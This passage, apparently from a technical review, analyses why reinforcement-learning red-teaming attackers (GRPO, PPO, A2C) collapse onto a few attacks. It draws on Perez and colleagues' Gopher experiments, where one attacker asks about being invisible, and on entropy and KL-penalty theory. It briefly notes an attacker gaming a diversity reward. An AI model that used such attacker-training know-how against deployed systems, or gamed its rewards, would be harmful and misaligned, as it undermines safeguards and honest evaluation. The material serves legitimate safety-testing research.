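Chance matters most at the start, when successes are rare. In the A/B example, a first batch of 64 contains A but not B 38% of the time, B but not A 13% of the time, both 34% of the time and neither 14% of the time. In about one run in eight, only the rarer attack gains from the first batch. GRPO makes this early gain large. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.9, compared with +1.0 for each success when half the group succeeds. A lone first success therefore gets the largest advantage possible for that group size, whether or not it is the best attack available.

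*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes GRPO as reinforcing the first high-reward solution it finds, but attributes this to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. The paper's own derivation does not support the word "first". Without an entropy bonus, the derived target distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward solution, or on all of them if several tie. The order in which training finds solutions does not affect this target, so it can matter only through sampling and updating.

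Random sampling can also make the policy favor one of two equally good attacks. Suppose a batch contains ten successes and the policy is equally likely to write A or B. About a quarter of such batches split five to five, and about a third split seven to three or worse. The attack with more copies gets more credit, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to write it in the next batch. Expected reward is the same for any mix of A and B, so it doesn't push the policy back toward even odds.

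Lochab and colleagues tested this with a small softmax policy that had three correct outputs among many wrong ones, so they could observe every probability exactly. The policy converged on one correct output if it started with a higher probability than the others. When all three started equal, GRPO amplified whichever one the early batches happened to contain more often, so the policy converged on an arbitrary one. They trained without a KL penalty, so the result shows the effect of the updates alone. The same process would explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended on the less likely integer.

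In Lochab and colleagues' setup, the random drift would stop if every output in a group were correct. An attacker's outputs rarely all succeed, because the target model's replies vary. If A and B each succeed 90% of the time, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure, so the policy keeps drifting even though neither attack is better.

### Committing too early to a sampled winner

An attacker can also commit to an attack that is clearly worse than another. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, traced this to the baseline, the number an algorithm subtracts from the reward to get the advantage. With a low baseline, almost everything the policy samples has a positive advantage, including failures. Each update makes whatever the policy has just done more likely, so the policy repeats it and soon does little else, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour.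 A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just done, so it tries other options.

Their proofs concern the natural policy gradient with sampled actions. The exact version treats A and B evenly, but the sampled version is far more erratic because it divides the reward by the probability of the sampled option. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, a single success by an attack with a probability of 1% raises its logit by 10 and its probability to above 99%.

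Chung and colleagues proved that, with two options worth 1 and 0 and a negative baseline, the policy has a nonzero chance of choosing the worthless option forever. They simulated this with a baseline of −1 and three step sizes, using 100 runs for each. The share of runs that ended on the worthless option rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They also ran a three-option problem that resembles the start of red teaming. The best option, worth 1, began with a probability of about 0.6%, a mediocre one worth 0.7 began at 12%, and a worthless one began at 88%. Some runs settled on the mediocre option even with the baseline that minimises noise in the gradient. When the baseline was the policy's true average reward, all 15 runs plotted reached the best option, though some were slow.

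That last result is mildly reassuring for GRPO, because its baseline is the group's mean reward, which estimates the policy's average. A2C and PPO are at greater risk because their critic can lag behind a rising success rate. The baseline would then be too low, and mediocre attacks would gain probability simply because the attacker sampled them.

Mei and colleagues explain that whether an algorithm gets stuck on one attack depends on how fast that attack's probability approaches 1 when training samples it every time. If the probability after k samples is 1 − 1/k, the chance of never trying another attack is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ and so on, which shrinks to zero. If the probability is 1 − 1/2^k, that chance levels off at about 29%. Ordinary softmax gradients behave like the first case and sampled natural gradients like the second.

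Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges in probability to the best option under the ordinary gradient. Under the natural gradient, the policy has some chance of settling entirely on any option. They regard PPO as derived from the natural gradient and suggest that this is why PPO's results depend so much on the random seed.

These theorems assume noise-free rewards and a single best option, so they do not cover ties or a target model whose replies vary. Even the good outcome in these theorems is a collapse for a tester, because the policy ends up writing only the best attack. Chung and colleagues' most general remedy is to sample from a separate distribution that gives every option a reasonable probability, then correct the updates for the difference. This works for a handful of options, but no distribution can give a reasonable probability to every text a language model might write.

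### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor p directly. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Under exact gradients, each logit then changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i·Σ r_k

and the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the A/B example, A and B would end at 50% each, whatever their starting odds. The same update results from minimising the forward KL divergence from the policy to a fixed target, the reward-proportional distribution, which explains why it covers every successful outcome.

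A policy that samples attacks in proportion to their reward can produce mostly gibberish, because judges can give gibberish a score above zero. If one good attack scores 1 and a thousand gibberish strings each score 0.25, the policy writes the good attack 0.4% of the time.

The most direct test of the cause is a grid experiment in which a policy moves step by step to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to endpoint A and seven to endpoint B, so an untrained policy reaches A more often. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples went to A. With inverse probability scaling and the same entropy bonus, the policy kept reaching both at similar rates. A failure to discover B therefore can't explain GRPO's collapse, and removing the frequency factor through scaling was enough to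 prevent it. The scaled policy still settled on a few paths to each endpoint. For an attacker, this would mean keeping several strategies but repeating the wording within each.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles with many valid answers, rewarding each valid answer with 1. They measured the share of all valid answers that the trained model produced:

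| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean rules | 10% | 61% |

Both versions included a KL penalty, so the ordinary penalty had not protected variety here.

In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability by its frequency within the group. An outcome gets the same total credit whether it appears once or ten times, but none if it does not appear. For outcomes much rarer than one per group, the expected credit is therefore again proportional to probability. In line with this, groups of four recovered only 17.6% of the valid causal graphs, barely more than ordinary GRPO.

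The other results from that test are less consistent. Sinha and colleagues set a floor on the estimated frequency to keep the scaling from becoming extreme. A higher floor weakens the correction. In groups of eight, a floor of 0.2 raised recovery from 27.5% to 42.0%. In groups of 32, the same floor gave 25.6%, while a floor of 0.1 gave 35.3%. If the frequency factor were the only cause, a fuller correction should not do worse.

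Because attackers write free text, all 16 attacks in a group may differ in at least one word. Each then has a frequency of 1/16, so the method multiplies every reward by 16, and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. To avoid this, the method would need to sort attacks into types before counting them.

Two other methods change the update differently. Lochab and colleagues keep GRPO's total credit for correct answers but shift it towards those that the current policy writes least often. On mathematics problems, this raised the variety of equations within correct solutions by up to 45%. Li and colleagues add a term that pushes the policy's preferences among the solutions in a group towards their relative rewards. On hard optimisation puzzles, their model's average solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Both methods act only on solutions already in the batch. The results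 support the view that updates contribute to collapse, but neither method was tried on an attacker.

### Attacks that share parameters

The ratio equation assumes that each attack has its own logit. In a language model, attacks don't have separate logits, because the same parameters produce every token of every attack. Even with the same rewards and starting probabilities, the result depends on how the parameters determine each attack's probability.

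The A/B example treats all failures as a single option, whose logit falls quickly during training. If the 97% probability of failure is instead spread evenly over a thousand failing texts, each of their logits barely moves, so A and B rise almost entirely through their own updates. The ratio of A to B then reaches about 48 to 1 at 50% success, instead of 6 to 1, and about 430 to 1 at 90%.

Suppose that A and B share an opening that no failing text has, and differ only in a later word. For a policy with separate logits at each point in the text, the exact update to a word's logit is the product of three factors: the probability of reaching that point, the word's probability, and how much better the text does after that word than it does on average from that point. Every continuation of the shared opening succeeds, so the third factor is zero at the word where A and B differ. Training makes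 the opening more likely, but the ratio of their probabilities stays at 2 to 1 as the success rate rises to 100%.

Collapse under the exact gradient therefore depends on where the attacks diverge. Even when the attacks share an opening, chance drift remains because GRPO gives every token of a text the same advantage. If a batch happens to contain extra copies of A, the word that distinguishes A from B receives undeserved credit.

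Sharing also lets a tactic spread from one goal to others, so it appears in more groups and receives credit there too. A tactic that succeeds early by chance on a few goals could therefore spread to all of them. The one-step model leaves out this effect because it treats each goal's list of attacks separately.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, observed an extreme version of this collapse in models that learned mathematics without an answer key. Each model was rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, along with the number of distinct answers, until the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. Ye and colleagues then applied updates only to the reasoning before the answer, not to the answer tokens, and replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a softer one.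 With these changes, training remained stable on three models.

Their reward measured how common an answer was, so a common answer gained from both the vote and the update. An attacker's judge scores the target model's reply and does not reward an attack for being common, so a tactic can spread across goals only if it keeps working on them.

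## A controlled test of three KL penalties at DeepMind in 2022

The theory so far describes simplified policies. Perez and colleagues ran the first experiment on a real attacker, which can show how much of the theory still applies. They trained the same attacker three times from the same starting point, against the same target model and with the same reward, but with a different KL penalty weight each time.

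### How DeepMind trained the attackers

The attacker and the target were both Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. A hand-written introduction before each conversation made the target act as a chatbot. The judge was a version of Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, which Perez and colleagues had trained on conversations where people deliberately provoked chatbots. It estimated the probability p that a reply was offensive, and a question succeeded if p was at least 0.5.

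DeepMind researchers compared four ways of producing questions. The zero-shot attacker, untrained for the task, produced 18,444 successful questions. The few-shot attacker received five zero-shot questions in its prompt, mostly ones that had drawn very offensive replies. For the supervised attacker, the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on 90% of the 18,444 successful questions, in a single pass to preserve variety. The last attacker began as a copy of the supervised one and then trained by reinforcement learning with A2C. The supervised attacker was therefore the reference model, and the KL penalty penalized the last attacker for moving away from a model that had already learned from successful attacks.

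The reward for a question was

r = −ln(1 − p)

and a text without a question mark earned −3. A reply that the judge scores at 0.5 earns 0.69, one at 0.9 earns 2.3 and one at 0.99 earns 4.6. The reward therefore keeps growing long after the reply counts as offensive.

The training loss combined the penalty with the A2C loss:

L = α · KL + (1 − α) · L_A2C

Perez and colleagues used α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. Dividing the loss by 1 − α gives the weight β = α/(1 − α) in the objective J, so β was about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. These β values are nominal because the training code also rescaled the critic's predictions as the rewards changed.

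### What Self-BLEU measures

BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, measures how many of a sentence's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Self-BLEU compares each text in a collection with others in the same collection, so a higher score means more repetition.

Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each attacker, the same number as in a set written by paid human adversaries. They compared each question with a sample of 1,000 from the same attacker and recorded its highest BLEU score. The standard BLEU formula counts shared sequences of one to four words, and it gives "If you were invisible, what would you do?" a score of about 48 against the same question with "for a day" added. Because only the closest match counts, even a varied collection scores well above zero.

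Self-BLEU gives a low score to two questions that use the same trick in different words, so it misses some repetition. Perez and colleagues also sampled until they had enough unique questions, so the scores exclude exact repeats, and the attackers probably repeated themselves more than the scores suggest. The scores cover both failed and successful questions, although a tester mostly cares about variety among the successful ones.

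Later researchers have made Self-BLEU part of training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises an attacker for resembling its earlier successful attacks, using both Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. A good Self-BLEU score is weaker evidence of variety after such training, because an attacker can game it, as RL-Hammer did with its diversity bonus.

### Success and variety at three strengths

The table gives the results for the 280-billion-parameter attacker and the human questions. For three-word sequences in the collected questions, the last two columns give the share that are unique and the entropy of their distribution. This entropy measures how varied the sampled text is, and is not the entropy of the policy.

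| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 9.08 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
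| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

At α = 0.4, reinforcement learning barely changed the supervised attacker. Its success rate rose by about five points and its attacks stayed almost as varied, which left it close to the human adversaries on both measures.

Most of the loss of variety happened between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35, where success doubled and the share of unique sequences fell by almost half. Lowering α to 0.3 raised success by about the same number of points, with a much smaller rise in Self-BLEU. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as their size implies, the questions at α = 0.4 are as varied as a text with about 7,500 equally common three-word sequences. The equivalent number is about 2,100 at α = 0.35 and about 900 at α = 0.3.

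The attacker at α = 0.3 put "invisible" in 78% of its questions. Perez and colleagues printed eleven randomly chosen questions from each attacker. One of the supervised attacker's questions begins with "If", as do two at α = 0.4 and all eleven at both α = 0.35 and α = 0.3. Only two of the questions at α = 0.35 mention being invisible, while eight at α = 0.3 contain "invisible". The samples are small, but it looks as though a moderately weak penalty let the attacker settle on one form of question, and a weaker one also let it settle on one topic.

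The invisibility question asks the chatbot what it would do if nobody could catch it, and the chatbot sometimes answers that it would spy on people. Zero-shot generation had already found this failure without reinforcement learning. When Perez and colleagues grouped the successful zero-shot questions by similarity, one group contained a question about becoming invisible, along with others about acting without rules or consequences.

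The invisibility questions also often failed. If they made up 78% of the output and only 42.3% of all questions succeeded, at most 54% of the invisibility questions can have succeeded.

### Why a weaker penalty raises success

Some of this pattern would appear in any attacker that reached its optimal distribution. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The optimal distribution is then

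π_λ(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

A small increase in λ raises the probability of texts that score above the average reward and lowers the rest, in proportion to their distance from the average. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

dE[r]/dλ = Σ π_λ(x) · (r(x) − E[r]) · r(x) = Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under π_λ. A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the optimal attacker's expected reward.

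The divergence from the reference model follows from the same formula. Taking the logarithm of π_λ/π_ref and averaging gives KL = λ · E[r] − ln Z, and ln Z changes at the rate E[r]. The E[r] terms cancel, which leaves

dKL/dλ = λ · Var(r)

Dividing one rate by the other shows that each extra unit of reward requires λ more nats of divergence. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) This amount rises as the penalty weakens, because the attacker first makes the improvements that need the least divergence per unit of reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the success rate, so a stronger penalty always lowers the success rate unless every attack already scores the same.

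Perez and colleagues describe lowering α as sacrificing diversity for expected reward, but the derivation links reward only to distance from the reference model. An attacker can move far from that model without becoming repetitive, for example by spreading its probability over thousands of different successful questions.

### How much variety the success had to cost

The success rates alone set a minimum for the divergence. Suppose the reference model succeeds with probability q and the trained attacker with probability s. Sorting outcomes into successes and failures cannot increase a KL divergence, so the attacker must have moved at least

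s · ln(s/q) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

from the reference model. With q = 0.087 for the supervised attacker, the minimum is about 0.015 nats per question for the success rate at α = 0.4, 0.15 at α = 0.35 and 0.40 at α = 0.3. The attacker can reach the minimum only if each question reliably succeeds or reliably fails.

An attacker that moved exactly 0.40 nats from the supervised attacker would write every successful question about 4.9 times as often, and every failing question about 0.63 times as often. Its successful questions would be as varied as the supervised attacker's. A successful question that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 200.

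Concentrating on invisibility is much more expensive. Perez and colleagues do not report how often the supervised attacker used the word, so the cost depends on an assumption:

| Share of questions with "invisible" before reinforcement learning | Least divergence needed to reach 78% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 3.1 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 nats |
| 1 in 3 | 0.4 nats |

The word would have had to appear in about a third of the supervised attacker's questions for the collapse to incur no more than the minimum penalty. None of the supervised attacker's eleven printed questions contains the word, and that attacker's three-word sequences were much more varied than such a frequency would suggest.

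The minimum of 0.40 nats is too low, however, because the chatbot's replies to the same question vary. Suppose the supervised attacker wrote good questions that succeed half the time and poor ones that succeed 5% of the time. To average 8.7%, about 8% of its questions must be good. To average 42.3%, about 83% must be good, and that shift requires a KL divergence of 1.6 nats. Even so, the attacker could make the shift by making every good question about ten times as likely. A question that started at 1 in 1,000 would then reach 1 in 100, far below 78%.

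The KL penalty did not force this collapse, because an equally successful but varied attacker that stayed closer to the reference model would have received a smaller penalty than the attacker Perez and colleagues obtained.

Their other experiments also show that success can rise without a loss of variety. They gave a 7-billion-parameter attacker few-shot prompts, without reinforcement learning, and favoured successful questions more and more strongly when choosing the examples. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed between 32.8 and 33.7. This method had a different drawback, because the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The rate of offensive replies also never came near 42%, and variety may be harder to keep at that level.

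### Reward gaps or updates

Differences in reward could make the invisibility questions optimal despite the KL penalty. By the odds formula with α at 0.3, if they started as 1 in 1,000 questions, they would make up 78% of the optimal distribution when they earned about 3.5 more reward than the other questions. Since at most 54% of them succeeded, the judge would typically have to score their offensive replies above 0.997. If they started as 1 in 100, a gap of 2.5 would be enough, and the offensive replies would have to score at least about 0.98.

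This explanation is plausible, because a classifier can easily be that confident about a crude reply. The shape of the reward also makes large gaps likely. Suppose one question draws a reply scored at 0.99 half the time and a harmless reply otherwise, while another always draws a reply scored at 0.6. The first has an average reward of 2.3 and the second only 0.92, although the second succeeds every time. If the reference model writes both equally often, the optimal attacker at α = 0.3 writes the first about 25 times as often as the second. The attackers were therefore trained to maximise something slightly different from the success rate in the table.

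The updates could also have caused the collapse by amplifying whatever the attacker sampled early. Perez and colleagues used an effective batch of 16 questions. At the supervised attacker's success rate, 23% of such batches would contain no offensive reply and another 36% would contain only one. Few questions therefore earned much credit in any early update. Which ones did depended largely on chance, and the fixed prompt did nothing to counter this.

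The sudden drop in variety between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35 fits both explanations. This change increased λ by only about a quarter, from 1.5 to 1.86, but a small increase can shift the optimal distribution sharply towards rarer, higher-scoring questions, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' two-option example. An attacker that amplifies its own samples can also lose variety quickly once the reward outweighs the penalty's pull towards the reference model.

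Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help show whether the attacker settled on invisibility because of luck in the early batches or because of the judge's rewards. Some runs should settle on another topic if the cause was luck, while nearly all should settle on invisibility if it was the rewards. The printed samples slightly favour the rewards, because a question about being invisible also appears at α = 0.4 and α = 0.35. But all three runs started from the same supervised attacker, and if it already leaned towards invisibility, training would have amplified that tendency in every run.

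### What the DeepMind runs leave open

Perez and colleagues report one result for each of the three values of α, with no error bars. Sampling error is a minor concern, because the standard error of a success rate over 2,598 questions is at most one percentage point. The variation between training runs could be much larger, and one run per value is not enough to estimate it. The order of the results is still fairly convincing, because Self-BLEU, the share of unique sequences, their entropy and a fourth measure based on word frequencies all rank the attackers the same way.

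The comparison is also slightly confounded, because lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the weight on the A2C loss from 0.6 to 0.7, so the reward signal grew by 17% as the penalty weakened. It is unclear from the finished attackers whether the run at α = 0.4 had settled or would have produced a narrower range of attacks with more training.

All three runs attacked the same chatbot, and a different one might not have had a weakness as easy to exploit as the invisibility question. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the final success rate, so any of its mistakes that the attackers learned to exploit would count as successes. The classifier was right about 84.5% of the time on human-labelled conversations.

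### Smaller attackers and later penalties

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the main steps with much smaller public models. Their attacker was GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, and their target was the chatbot BlenderBot. They used PPO instead of A2C and kept a KL penalty, but did not vary its strength. They varied the starting point, which DeepMind had held fixed, by training one supervised attacker on successful zero-shot questions and another on successful few-shot questions.

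| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.67% | 37.00 |
| Few-shot | 14.7% | 39.48 |
| Supervised on zero-shot questions | 3.71% | 45.02 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 4.15% | 38.81 |
| Supervised on few-shot questions | 42.05% | 50.96 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 68.91% | 59.48 |

The attacker that started from few-shot questions gained 27 points of success and became more repetitive. Srivastava and colleagues found the same sexually explicit word in 83% of its lines, and that word was already frequent in the few-shot questions before reinforcement learning. The attacker that started from zero-shot questions hardly improved, and its Self-BLEU fell. The same reinforcement learning recipe can therefore produce a repetitive or a fairly varied attacker, depending on its starting point. The collapse onto one word seems partly inherited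 from the few-shot questions. This is consistent both with the optimal distribution preserving the reference model's preferences and with updates amplifying attacks that are already common. Each result again comes from a single run, so the fall in Self-BLEU may be noise.

Hong and colleagues later varied the strength of the penalty, β, trying values above and below their usual 0.001 with three random seeds per method. Their attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, received the first four words of a film review and added a few more. A similar small model then continued the text. Higher values of β made the attacks more varied but less often successful, and no value made them both varied and successful.

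Hong and colleagues calculated diversity only among prompts that had drawn a toxic reply, which avoids one weakness of DeepMind's measurements. They drew samples of 100 such prompts at a time, so an attacker with more successes did not look more repetitive just because it had more texts to compare. The tradeoff between success and variety therefore holds for successful attacks too, at least in this small setting. But they pooled every prompt the attacker wrote during training, so their scores can hide how narrow the final attacker was.

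They argue that a strong penalty hurts because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at attacking. This agrees with the minimum-divergence formula, in which a given success rate requires more divergence as the reference model's success rate falls. They also got about the same success with more variety on this task by adding an entropy bonus and rewards for novel prompts, so the tradeoff they measured while varying β was not a limit on what the attacker could do.

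Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty in *RedRFT* by removing it. They used GPT-2 as both attacker and target, with three seeds and a penalty weight of 0.001. Their default attackers also used LoRA, which leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. When they removed only the penalty, an attacker with novelty rewards scored about the same on a combined measure of toxicity and novelty. It scored much worse when they removed both the penalty and LoRA.

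This comparison supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA is necessary, but not their conclusion that the penalty is too. With LoRA in place, removing the penalty made little difference. That is unsurprising at a weight of 0.001, since even a shift of 4.9 nats would lower the attacker's reward by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tava used a KL weight of 0.005 and did not vary it. At that weight, the penalty for the same shift would be about 0.025, equal to the reward from two and a half successes in a hundred attempts, and GRPO's normalisation usually weakens the penalty further. At DeepMind's weakest setting, the penalty would be 2.1, on a scale where a reply scored at 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3. The reward scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the penalties used to train these later attackers were far too weak to discourage the kind of concentration that DeepMind saw.

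## Entropy measurements during PPO and GRPO training

The KL weights used to train Hong and colleagues' attackers and Tava's were too small to keep the attackers near their starting points. PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch can move the policy. Entropy measurements during training indicate how much that limit protects variety, although nearly all come from models trained on mathematics or programming.

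### What clipping limits

One round of PPO has five steps:

1. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, and the program stores the probability that the attacker gave each token.
2. The judge scores the target model's replies. At each token the program subtracts β · ln(π/π_ref) from the reward, which applies the KL penalty, and then subtracts the critic's prediction to get the advantage A.
3. For each token, the program divides the probability under the parameters in training by the stored one. This ratio, ρ, starts at 1.
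4. Several gradient steps raise the average of min[ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A], where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. Some versions add a bonus for entropy.
5. The program discards the batch, and the updated attacker writes the next one.

If ε is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases above 12% when the token's advantage is positive and decreases below 8% when it is negative. The probability can still move past these limits because all tokens share parameters, so updates for other tokens can change it too.

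*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, while clipping measures it from the policy that generated the latest batch. Because that policy changes every round, clipping doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model.

The clipping prevents little, as a short calculation shows. Suppose an attack has ten tokens, each with a 50% probability given the ones before it. The attacker writes it about once in a thousand tries, or once or twice in a batch of the size Tava used. If each token's probability is multiplied by 1.2 each round, the attack makes up 23% of the output after three rounds, and after four the attacker could be writing nothing else. The clipping would allow steps this large, though real learning rates are usually too small to produce them.

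GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but computes the advantage from the group instead of a critic. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, and estimates it for each sampled token as u − ln u − 1, where u = π_ref/π. This estimate correctly averages to the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), but its gradient is (1 − u) times the gradient of ln π. Averaged over the policy's own samples, that is the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). An attacker trained with GRPO can therefore end up with a forward penalty by accident.

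In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested clipping and a KL penalty together on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They first trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on unseen problems peaked. They then continued with clipping and a KL penalty towards that best version. Without the penalty, accuracy fell at once. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a weight of 1 stopped both the fall and further learning. Stronger penalties cut the reverse divergence sharply but the forward divergence much less, as expected if the policy had dropped some of the reference model's solutions. The results were similar with a second estimator whose gradient does follow the reverse divergence, so GRPO's estimator does not explain them. However, the experiment showed a collapse in accuracy, and the link to lost variety is an inference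 from the two divergences.

### Why entropy falls when likely outputs score well

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how one update changes entropy. They use the same softmax policy as the earlier A/B example. If the logits change by small amounts Δz_i, each probability changes by

Δp_i = p_i · (Δz_i − Σ p_k·Δz_k)

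An option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Putting this into H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i leaves

ΔH ≈ −Σ p_i · (Δz_i − Σ p_k·Δz_k) · ln p_i = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Cov is the covariance, taken under the policy, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Under the ordinary policy gradient, Δz_i is the learning rate η times p_i·a_i, the same product that drives the ratio equation, so

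ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, p·a)

For the natural policy gradient, the second term is the advantage a alone. In both cases, entropy falls when likely outputs have high advantages and rises when the successes are outputs the policy rarely produces. Halving η halves the change at each step but not its direction.

A given level of entropy is hard to interpret because an attacker that nearly always fails in one way can have the same entropy as one that nearly always succeeds in one way. In the A/B example, A starts at 2% of the output, B at 1% and failures at 97%. If all the failures are the same text, the entropy is 0.15. Successes are rare at this point, so the covariance is negative and entropy rises, reaching about 0.90 when half the attacks succeed. It then falls back to 0.15 at 99% success.

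Real failures take many forms, which makes the fall much larger and even harder to read. If the 97% is spread evenly over a thousand failing texts, the entropy starts at about 6.85. An attacker that dropped every failure and kept A and B at 2 to 1 would end at 0.64. It would have lost more than 90% of its entropy without any change in the variety of its successes. Entropy splits exactly into three parts:

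H = H(success or failure) + s · H(successes) + (1 − s) · H(failures)

Here s is the success rate. A tester cares about the middle part, H(successes), and training logs usually report only the total.

Cui and colleagues checked the covariance formula by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and without clipping. The measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large at first and smaller later, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. Their abstract says the two "matched exactly", but similar curves from one model don't establish an exact match. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) provides a stronger test, with 11 training runs and 44 intervals between saved versions of the models. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of the 44 intervals, and the median error in the predicted size of the change was 12.7%.

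The formula has two weaknesses. It is a first-order approximation, so it leaves out the variety lost by chance. When two attacks are equally likely, ln p is the same for both, so the covariance is zero whatever their advantages. But a chance shift in one batch from 50/50 to either 60/40 or 40/60 lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also criticizes the formula for treating different states as equivalent. The derivation compares options at a single point in a text, but Cui and colleagues' token-level version compares tokens from many points in many texts.

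### Entropy and accuracy in eleven models

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used several algorithms, including GRPO, with ε at 0.2 and no KL penalty. Entropy here means the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

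On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the shares were 94% and 93%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern as common under PPO and GRPO. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind used on such problems.)

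For each model and task, one curve related accuracy R to entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, so accuracy rises linearly as the model's effective number of choices per token falls, reaching its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. For the Qwen models, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve.

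The close fit does not establish that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy, because two quantities that both change quickly at first and then level off will often lie on a smooth curve. Later experiments by Cui and colleagues weaken the causal interpretation. They found that very few tokens dominate the covariance: the average covariance is 5.65 among the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 over all tokens. They tested two methods that target these tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to such tokens.

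| Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

The accuracy figures are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov, and accuracy still rose. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and entropy under these interventions, and they note that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes cases where low entropy accompanied useful learning and a run where entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. So an attacker may well be able to keep much more entropy without succeeding less often.

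Clipping a few extreme tokens may do less for variety among successful texts, because the pressure on entropy there is spread over many ordinary tokens. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* separated tokens by whether the text succeeded. The top 1% of tokens held 70–99% of the positive covariance in failed texts but only 5–18% in successful ones.

### What an entropy bonus rewards

An older remedy is to add η·H to the training objective, where η is now the weight of the bonus. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the KL divergence from a policy to the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, is

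KL(π‖uniform) = ln V − H(π)

Since ln V is a constant, the bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token equal probability. The program computes the bonus separately at each point in a sampled text, and it pushes the next token's probabilities towards uniform. The gradient normally treats the sampled text as fixed, so the bonus doesn't reward an opening for leading to more varied attacks later.

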